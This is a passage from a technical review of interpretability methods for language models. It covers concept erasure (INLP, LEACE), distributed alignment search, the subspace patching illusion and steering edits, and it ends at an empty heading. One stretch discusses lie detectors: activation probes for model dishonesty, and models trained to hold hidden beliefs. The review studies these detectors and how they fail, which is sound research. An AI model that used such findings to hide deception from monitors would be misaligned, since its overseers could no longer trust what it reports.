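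One version of the model RoBERTa got 79.8% of the examples right. Using INLP to remove either of these properties from its final activation lowered probe accuracy by 40 to 46 points but changed the model's own accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing both properties together changed the model's accuracy by 0.3 points. When the correct answer was itself treated as a property and removed, probe accuracy fell from 78% to about 41%, but the model still got 78.2% of the examples right.

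The model couldn't have done this without the answer, so its activation must still have contained the answer in some form that the probes missed. The researchers suspect that INLP removed too few directions, because the properties have only two or three labels and the activation probably stores the same information many times. Removing a few random directions never had an effect either, so that comparison was uninformative. Another version of RoBERTa did lose 16.5 points when they removed the answer, but only 1.7 when they removed both properties.

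The same problem weakens the conclusion about phrase boundaries in BERT. The phrase-boundary properties had two labels each, and INLP removed at most 36 of the 768 dimensions.

The researchers then reversed the procedure and kept only the directions that INLP had found, a method they call mnestic probing. Accuracy rose much faster when they added directions for the answer, or for the two properties combined, than when they added random ones. The model could therefore use these directions, although it did not need them. For the property of reversing the inference, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions.

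### Mean projection and LEACE

Removing fewer directions would reduce accidental damage. Mean projection uses group averages instead of a series of classifiers. For a concept with two values, it applies the basic erasure step once, with the difference-of-means vector $\Delta\mu$ in place of a probe's weights, which makes the two averages equal. With more labels, it removes one direction per label, also in one step.

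LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept, and changes the activations as little as possible in achieving this. For two values, the formula comes to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. LEACE also moves activations along $\Delta\mu$, but it uses the discriminant direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ to decide how far to move each one.

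In the earlier example with correlated components, $\Delta\mu$ was $(1, 0)$ and the discriminant was proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. If the overall average is zero, mean projection turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0, x_2)$, and LEACE turns it into $(0.8x_2, x_2)$. LEACE keeps the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ predicts because that part is unrelated to the concept. With two groups of equal size, the average squared change is 1.25 for mean projection and 0.61 for LEACE.

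The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and how well they predict on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can sometimes still rank examples by the concept after their averages become equal. Nonlinear layers may also detect what a linear classifier can't. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* warns that a variant of LEACE that uses each example's label can increase the information available to nonlinear methods. The guarantee also doesn't protect information needed for the task. If the concept and the answer are correlated, the difference between the averages includes part of the answer, so erasing that difference removes that part too. A newer method called SPLINCE preserves the activations' covariance with the answer, but only for a task that the researcher has specified.

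Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, while the other two removed between 12 and 45. Each cell of the table gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without an edit was 94.1%.

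| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Word class, 45 labels | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Word class, 12 labels | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions when the method was mean projection or LEACE, but with INLP it did less harm for two of the three properties. For the 45 word classes, this reversed the original result, in which random removal had left accuracy at 56.5%. INLP needed more rounds this time, and its random comparison removed nearly every dimension.

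Most of the original drops also disappeared. Removing grammatical role lowered accuracy by 87 points with INLP in the original study, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. All three methods brought linear probes close to the majority rate, so most of INLP's damage was probably unrelated to the information those probes could detect. The results of giving the grammatical role labels back support this, since accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

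The comparison with random directions is not entirely fair, because removing the same number of directions can change the activations by different amounts. In the hidden-word version of the experiment, INLP's 738 directions for grammatical role overlapped so much that the activations lost only 425 independent dimensions. The average cosine between original and edited activations was 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after random removal, so random removal changed the activations much more. For mean projection, removing the property changed the activations more than removing random directions did, with cosines of 0.81 and 0.97 respectively. Matching the size of the change would make the newer methods' advantage more convincing. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tested only BERT and reported a single run.

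### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Task performance is an indirect way to find out what an edit removed. Canby and colleagues instead measure what was removed with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes used for editing. Their test sentences have a gap for the verb, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The model should choose "locks" because "boy" is singular, and the grammatical number of "keys" should not matter.

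Completeness measures how far the edit achieved its aim. Let $\hat{P}$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit. The aim of a swap is a distribution $P^*$ that gives probability 1 to the new value. The aim of a deletion is a uniform distribution $U$ over the $k$ possible values. Then

$$C_{\text{swap}} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad C_{\text{delete}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U).$$

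Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is just the difference in the probability of either value. Selectivity measures how little the edit changed another property:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{Q}, Q)}{m},$$

where $Q$ and $\hat{Q}$ are the probe's probabilities for that property before and after the edit, and $m$ is the largest change possible from $Q$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

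$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

Suppose a researcher tries to make "boy" plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The distance from the aim is 0.1, so $C = 0.9$. For "keys", the probability of "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The largest fall possible was 0.8, so $S = 1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$, and

$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.625}{0.9 + 0.625} \approx 0.74.$$

The harmonic mean penalises an edit that does well on only one measure. An edit with no effect could have a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.5, but its reliability is 0.

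In the December 2025 version of their study, Canby and colleagues compared six methods. The table gives the reliability of the three they ran on all five models, at the last layer and at each method's best strength. AlterRep uses INLP's directions to swap a value instead of deleting it. FGSM, a technique for fooling classifiers, trains a nonlinear probe and raises or lowers each number in the activation by the same small amount, whichever pushes the probe towards the new value.

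| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear deletion) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| AlterRep (linear swap) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (nonlinear swap) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Every method became less selective as it became more complete. The nonlinear swaps were more reliable than the linear methods in every model and layer except the last three layers of BERT. INLP, which removes a concept, beat AlterRep, which swaps it, in all three Pythia models, so swapping is not inherently better than removal.

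More complete edits generally had a larger effect on the model's choice of verb, as they should if the model uses the subject's number. However, in Pythia-160M, the nonlinear methods affected behaviour most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were almost perfectly complete but much less selective. A researcher who picked the strength with the largest behavioural effect would therefore have changed more than necessary.

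These scores depend on the validation probes and on which other properties the researcher checks. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on data in which the two numbers were independent, which should keep the probes from confusing them. But they checked only one other property, so an edit with a selectivity of 1 could still have changed tense or the meaning of the sentence. An edit designed to fool one probe may also fool another. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same with linear validation probes, which makes this less likely to explain the scores but doesn't rule it out.

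An edit can also score well by directly raising the logit of the expected word. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, change an activation in whichever direction most raises the logit of one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is". At the last layer, this amounts to adding a multiple of $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. The method uses no probe for grammatical number, yet it was more reliable than the earlier methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. A probe is likely to classify a last-layer activation that favours "are" as plural, whether or not the model's representation of the subject has changed. High reliability therefore doesn't show whether an edit changed the concept or only promoted a word.

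### Deleting a value and swapping it

A deletion tests whether the model needs the information, while a swap tests whether changing the information is enough to change the answer, so their results can differ. Suppose a model stores the subject's number twice, as $t_1$ and $t_2$, both $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural, and chooses the verb by the sign of $t_1 + t_2$. Deleting $t_1$ from a singular sentence leaves a sum of 1, so the verb stays singular. Replacing $t_1$ with $-2$ makes the sum $-1$, so the verb becomes plural. The deletion shows that the model doesn't need $t_1$, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use it.

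Deleting grammatical number should make the model give "locks" and "lock" similar probabilities, but general damage could easily have the same effect. Swapping the number should make the model strongly favour "lock" and otherwise behave as before, which damage is much less likely to cause. A moderate swap also gives the later layers a value they ordinarily receive, whereas a deletion gives them an English subject with no number, which may be unlike anything the model has processed.

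Like steering, a successful swap can still change behaviour through a correlate of the concept. Researchers sometimes call the result of a swap a counterfactual, but Khorasani and colleagues consider "intervention" more accurate. The experiment replaces one activation and doesn't show what would have happened if the text had been different.

Swapping can also reveal differences between concepts. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for the number of English verbs and used it to control the number of the next verb in two language models. The same approach did not let them control grammatical gender in French.

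A swap also lets researchers test predictions in both directions. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used AlterRep on sentences like "The pilot that the guards know ___ late". BERT should fill the gap with "is", to agree with "pilot". If it treated the gap as part of the clause about the guards, it might use "are". Pushing the activation towards "inside the clause" raised the probability of an error by up to 14 points, as predicted. Pushing it towards "outside the clause" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars.

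The second result may be small because the probability of an error was only 8% to begin with, and BERT usually represented the gap as outside the clause already. Sentences that BERT gets wrong because it represents the gap as inside the clause would leave more room for improvement and provide the repair test that Harding recommends.

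## Subspaces that change answers without encoding the concept

To swap a concept's value, researchers need to know which directions in the activation to edit. They can get these from a probe, or they can search for them by adjusting a set of directions until swaps along them change the model's answers as their hypothesis predicts. The search selects directions for producing the predicted behaviour, so that behaviour is weaker evidence of what the directions encode.

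### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard form of this search, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS begins with a hypothesis about the model's intermediate steps, written as a small algorithm. In one of the paper's tasks, a network receives four objects and outputs whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, that is, whether both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm computes whether $w = x$, then whether $y = z$, and compares the results. If the network does the same, replacing its value for $w = x$ with the opposite value from another input should reverse its answer.

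DAS looks for $k$ directions that carry this value. Let the rows of $U$ be these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. With $h$ from the original input and $h'$ from the second one, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + U^\top U\,(h' - h),$$

which for $k = 1$ is the patch along a single direction. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts $U$ to minimise

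$$\mathcal{L}(U) = -\sum_i \log p\,(y_i^* \mid \tilde{h}_i),$$

where $y_i^*$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions to use.

Geiger and colleagues show why the search is useful with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The hidden numbers are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ for $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $(0.60, 1.28)$ for $p = q = 1$. Copying the first number from the second case into the first gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54. The network therefore outputs "false", although $p$ and $q$ should now both be true. Undoing the rotation first recovers $p$ and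 $q$, and the same swap then gives "true". Someone who patched only individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't store $p$.

DAS scored 100% on the matching task, and also on a language task where a model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by one word. The hypothesised variable in the language task was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then examined both subspaces and found that the one for entailment consisted of separate representations of the two words. The model could work out the relation from these, so swapping them changed its answers just as swapping a stored relation would. They could not break down the subspace for $w = x$ in this way. A perfect score therefore did not show whether a subspace stored the relation itself or only representations from which the model could compute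 it.

### Selecting for the effect

Researchers build a difference-of-means vector without looking at the model's behaviour, so steering with it can fail to change that behaviour. DAS, by contrast, trains on the behaviour itself. Testing on new examples shows whether the effect generalises, but any direction that reliably produces the effect will pass, whatever it encodes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of methods for locating causes inside models, warns that optimising to find such subspaces introduces confounds.

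The subspace that a search finds can also be unrelated to the one a probe reads. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked language models how many days lie between two dates. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe recovered the dates almost perfectly, but removing its directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. They then used a version of DAS that looks for the directions whose removal does the most harm. Removing four of these cut accuracy from 42% to zero. The average angle between the two subspaces was 88 degrees, about what one would expect by chance. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, it is roughly

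$$\arccos\sqrt{k/d},$$

or 88.3 degrees for $k = 2$ and $d = 2304$.

The collapse in accuracy is poor evidence that the second subspace encodes durations, because the search selected for lower accuracy. The study has better evidence. The drop was 12.6 times the average drop on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, and autoencoder features aligned with the subspace responded to phrases such as "past 24 hours".

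### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can make a model behave as if a concept had changed even when the model doesn't use the concept at that location. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the concept but has no effect on the output. The second determines the output but is 0 on every real input.

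Now patch along $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking $h = (-1, 0)$ and $h' = (1, 0)$. The readings along $u$ are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\tilde{h} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching in the opposite direction changes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$ and the output to $-1$. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second has the same value in both runs. The combined patch changes the output because it uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which the output depends on.

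This direction also works perfectly as a probe, since its reading always has the same sign as the concept. It therefore passes both a decoding test and a causal test, even though the concept never affects the output on real inputs. The inserted reading comes from a real run, but the resulting activation, $(0, 1)$, never occurs naturally.

A search for a large effect would tend to select this mixture. Patching along $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes the output by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is greatest at 45 degrees, where the two coordinates have equal weight.

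Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then mentions John again as giving someone a drink, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads but contributes little. Its 3,072 hidden numbers affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect.

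They used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream, then patched them between sentences with the two names in opposite order. The table's first figure is the average reduction in the logit gap between the correct and the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average. The second figure is the share of answers that flipped. The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that can't affect later computation. For the residual stream, they judged this by what the later heads read.

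| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly helped the model give the correct name, so the MLP was not passing on the signal that its DAS direction appeared to carry. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though the disconnected part had no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. In the version published the following year, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

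They expect the illusion to be common. Any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream receives their signal, so its hidden activations will usually correlate with the concept. The MLP can also write almost anything into the stream, so some direction in the MLP's hidden activations can imitate the signal. They demonstrated the effect in two tasks, though, and argue only informally that it is common.

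### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can make a faithful direction look illusory. They use a small network from Makelov et al., with hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the signal. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a remainder $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

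That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to length one. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it restores the faithful direction's full effect, because the remainder points along $(0, 2, 1)$ and patching along that direction copies the other run's output exactly. The illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has a remainder along the same line, so rescaling restores its full effect too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. The test can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it.

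Replacing the whole activation is a better check on whether a component passes on the concept. In the two-coordinate example, it turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0. It also had almost no effect when applied to the MLP in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", arguing that these directions are facts about how the network represents information. The two-coordinate example lends this some support, because it can be described another way. Let $a = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is then $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, and on real inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal and opposite. On this description, the model has two representations of the concept whose effects cancel, and the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged this equivalence but thought it implausible that so many MLPs contained pairs that cancel perfectly.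 The choice of description matters less for the content claim than the dispute suggests, because under both, the direction carries the concept, but the concept does not affect the output through this component on any real input.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues regard a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85% in the language model Alpaca. They add that the logit gap can halve when the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average gap was about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing that gap by 46.7% would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial change but seldom enough to reverse the answer.

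The reply's criticism of the second task is more persuasive. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. DAS could therefore succeed by learning to return the other prompt's answer, without finding how the model stores locations. The 2024 version of their paper, which Geiger co-wrote, says that the illusion seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger also helped write the reply. The 2024 version recommends searching in the residual stream, where no path bypasses the edit, and testing a direction's role by more than its effect on the output.

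### From truth directions to verdicts

Truth is a harder concept to find than name position, because researchers don't already know how a model represents it. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose negated sentences had defeated early truth probes, also tested the method of Collin Burns and colleagues, which uses no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that minimise

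$$(1 - p_+ - p_-)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. On simple facts about science and companies, the probes met both conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time, so, as with DAS, optimising the objective did not find the concept.

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark added causal evidence in *The Geometry of Truth*. By editing activations along candidate truth directions, they made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such statements linearly. They also found that the difference-of-means direction identified truth better than other linear probes.

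These interventions show that the directions affect the models' judgements, which the earlier probing results could not show. But editing a direction would flip those judgements whether it represents truth or the verdict the model is about to give. Truth and verdict agree whenever the model is right, so researchers need cases where the model is wrong to tell which one the direction represents.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS to three language models that had to judge whether arithmetic was correct. It found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could steer wrong predictions towards the right ones. On new examples, however, a probe trained to read the true answer from this subspace performed at chance, while one trained to read the model's own prediction was always right. The paper concluded that the subspace encodes a bias towards one prediction.

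Together, the two probe results imply that the models' predictions were no better than chance on these examples. If a probe could read the prediction perfectly, using the prediction as the probe's guess at the truth would make it right as often as the model. So if the best available score for truth was chance, the model can't have done better than chance either. This makes the test sharp, because the prediction gave no clue to the truth.

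A subspace can correct mistakes without encoding the true answer. Suppose a model wrongly accepts $7 + 5 = 13$. Patching in the verdict from an equation it rejected makes it reject this one too, which is correct. The researcher supplied the information about which verdict is right by choosing the second equation. This limits Harding's suggestion that repairing specific mistakes is good evidence about content. When a question has only two answers, any edit that reverses the verdict repairs every mistake. Her example avoids this problem because she corrects an intermediate label, the word class of "waltzes", and predicts that a later judgement will improve.

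The models did better when prompted to write out their reasoning first, and the study reports that they did so by bypassing the subspace. If the subspace had held their assessment of the arithmetic, one would expect better reasoning to improve its contents rather than bypass it. Its control over the answer therefore depends on the prompt. This result would be less convincing alone, since a model might store its assessment in different places when it answers immediately and when it reasons first.

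Conversely, in *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could decode whether a model's reasoning was on the right track, but found no direction that consistently improved the reasoning. They tried probes, average differences and direct optimisation on a 3-million-parameter model they had trained on arithmetic puzzles that require searching and backtracking.

Lie detectors have the same problem as truth probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A model playing a character may accept a claim without believing it, and the probes' training data had not separated truth from other properties.

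Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that their written reasoning revealed. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but did much worse on these 13 models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of the judge's advantage came from selecting models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

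### Aligning any network with any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation before swapping values, and a rotation is a linear operation. A model might store a concept in a more complicated way, so researchers could allow any reversible map $\phi$, swap values in $\phi(h)$ and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the method uninformative. If $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complex, it can align any network with any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

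- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input leaves a distinct activation, $\phi$ can label each activation with the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can send the result to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce the answer.

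Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size while the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training. A network that can't do a task can't be using the concept to do it, so these scores came from the maps.

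Restricting the map to linear functions rules out these extreme cases. In the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Linearity also doesn't guarantee the right label, since the illusory direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

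Another useful restriction is to test the map on material it was not trained on. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn one from limited data that also works on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map scored poorly. A map that captured how the model represents name order should have been much less affected by new names.

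Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combined several restrictions in response to this result. They gave models texts like "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and looked for a subspace that determines which colour the model gives. They used a linear map with at most four dimensions and counted only the effect beyond that of random subspaces and an untrained patch. They also tested each subspace on kinds of context it had not been trained on. In three model families, a subspace trained on one kind, such as fiction, belief, the past or a hypothetical, also controlled the model's answers in the others.

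DAS had not optimised for this transfer, so it is better evidence than the original effect. A direction that only passed along the other prompt's colour might transfer too, especially in Qwen2.5-3B, where the researchers edited layer 34 of 36. This explanation is less likely in the other two models, which they edited a little past halfway. A further experiment separated the colour from its consequences by adding a rule that assigned objects to people according to colour. Steele and colleagues found one subspace that changed which person the model inferred and a different one that changed which colour it reported.

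## Changing what a model computes from or only what it answers

Suppose a calculator holds a running total of 7 and the next instruction is to add 5. Changing the stored total to 9 makes it display 14 instead of 12. Leaving the total alone and forcing the display to show 14 has the same result. But if the next instruction is to double the total instead, the calculator displays 18 after the first edit and still displays 14 after the second.

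An edit to a language model can change a value that the model uses in later steps, or it can just make a particular answer more likely. The second kind of edit can work without changing the model's representation of the concept, so its success does not support the claim that the edited representation encodes that concept.

### A task with a known next step

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task in which every change to a stored value has a known consequence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. The eight states are $1$, $i$, $j$, $k$ and their negatives, which make up the quaternion group. Each move multiplies the current state from the left by $i$, $j$, $-i$ or $-j$, according to the rules

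$$i^2 = j^2 = k^2 = -1, \qquad ij = k = -ji, \qquad jk = i = -kj, \qquad ki = j = -ik.$$

The symbol depends only on which moves have occurred, but the sign also depends on their order. Starting from 1, $i$ followed by $j$ gives $ji = -k$, while $j$ followed by $i$ gives $ij = k$. The model reads and writes arbitrary letters in place of these symbols and signs.

Suppose the model has written $-k$. The researchers edit the activation at that point so that it represents $k$, but leave $-k$ in the text. The table gives the next state if the model continues from $-k$ and if it continues from $k$.

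| Next move | From the original state $-k$ | From the edited state $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ | $j$ | $-j$ |
| $j$ | $-i$ | $i$ |

After the edit, the next sign should be negative if the move is $i$ and positive if it is $j$. An edit that merely favoured one sign would be right for only one of these moves.

To make the edit, Shih and colleagues first averaged the model's activations at layer 12 for each state. If $\mu(s)$ is the average for the current state and $\tilde{s}$ is the same symbol with the opposite sign, the edited activation is

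$$\tilde{h} = h + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big),$$

where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace $U$. They call this subspace a register. The full activation has 3,584 dimensions, and the edit turned out to need only one or two. Like many steering vectors, it is a difference of means, so the case for treating it as a change of state rests on the tests and not on how the researchers built it.

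They scored the edit by whether the next sign fitted the edited state or the original one:

$$R = P(\text{sign fits } \tilde{s}), \qquad \mathrm{CUS} = P(\text{sign fits } \tilde{s}) - P(\text{sign fits } s).$$

$R$ is the register agreement. CUS (counterfactual update selectivity) ranges from −1, if the model always continues from the original state, to 1, if it always continues from the edited one.

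The register agreement was 0.80, with a CUS of 0.595. For the dihedral group $D_8$, which has the same number of states but a different rule for the sign, the figures were 0.91 and 0.825. Random edits of the same rank and edits outside the register reached an agreement of only about 0.02, because the model almost always continued from the original state.

The original model and a copy fine-tuned only on final answers scored close to chance (0.5). But a probe could read the current sign perfectly in all three models, because the sign was the letter written at that position. Only the model that had learned to write its intermediate states used the current sign to compute the next one.

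### Ruling out a ready-made answer

The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the activation at the current state could already contain the next answer. The edit might then replace one prepared answer with another, and the model would appear to compute from the edited state without doing so.

Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that leads to the opposite sign. If the edit supplied an answer, the swap should make no difference. But the model gave the sign for the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the sign for the other move, and 68 points more often in $D_8$.

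They also inserted an activation from a real run that had reached the edited state but had a different next move. For example, they might take $k$ from a run whose next move is $j$, which leads to $i$ in the table, and insert it where the next move is $i$, which leads to $-j$. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other run's continuation in 20%. In $D_8$, the split was 90% to 10%. A second model, Mistral-7B, did better on all these tests, with register agreement of 0.93 and 0.94 in the two groups.

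In these experiments, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the Qwen model wrote its own states, the agreement was 0.90 in $D_8$ but 0.66 in the quaternion group, below the 0.70 threshold they had set beforehand. Later states usually followed from the edited one too, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model had already written a state that followed from the edit and could read it from the text.

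The tests rule out a fixed answer and a copied one, but the model could still have computed from the original state, with the edit then reversing the outcome. The results would be the same, because reversing the current sign always reverses the next one: $i(-k) = -(ik)$, and the same holds for every move and state. Editing the symbol would show whether the model computes from the edited state or the original one, because changing $k$ to $j$ has a different effect for each move. Even if the edit only reversed the outcome, the edited value combines with the move as a sign should, which is much better evidence for the content claim than a changed answer.

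The experiment shows that a model can have a register of this sort, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Shih and colleagues trained the models to write down their states and knew the exact rule for updating them. Sentiment and truthfulness have no such rule, and nobody trained the models to track them in writing.

### Function vectors and the register

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact signal, which they called a function vector, of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this vector to another prompt, even one without examples, could make the model perform the task. They took function vectors to represent the task itself. They also found that the vectors often contain information about the range of possible outputs, but this information alone was not enough to rebuild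 a working vector.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* shows how much a function vector can depend on the form of the expected answer. Researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B towards giving the opposite of "salty". A function vector built from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One built from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one built from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A concept vector made "sweet" more likely in all three cases.

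Shih and colleagues built function vectors for the quaternion task to test whether they wrote to the register. Steering with them produced the intended next sign in 64.3% of new examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. One cannot tell from the outputs alone whether both edits changed the same stored value. The function-vector edit was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, the median cosine between them was 0.254, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the register. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering was not a direct write to the register.

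I'd be the wrong conclusion, though, to infer that the register played no part.

 The extra length partly makes up for the low cosine. Going by the medians, steering with the function vector also moves the activation along the register edit by about

$$2.19 \times 0.254 \approx 0.56$$

of the register edit's own length. The full register edit covers the distance between the averages for the two signs, so 0.56 goes just past the midpoint, which might be enough to reverse the sign for later layers. Steering with the function vector after removing this part would show how much of the effect depends on it. Shih and colleagues allow that later layers may turn the vector into a register value, or that the model may have another register.

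### Steering at natural size

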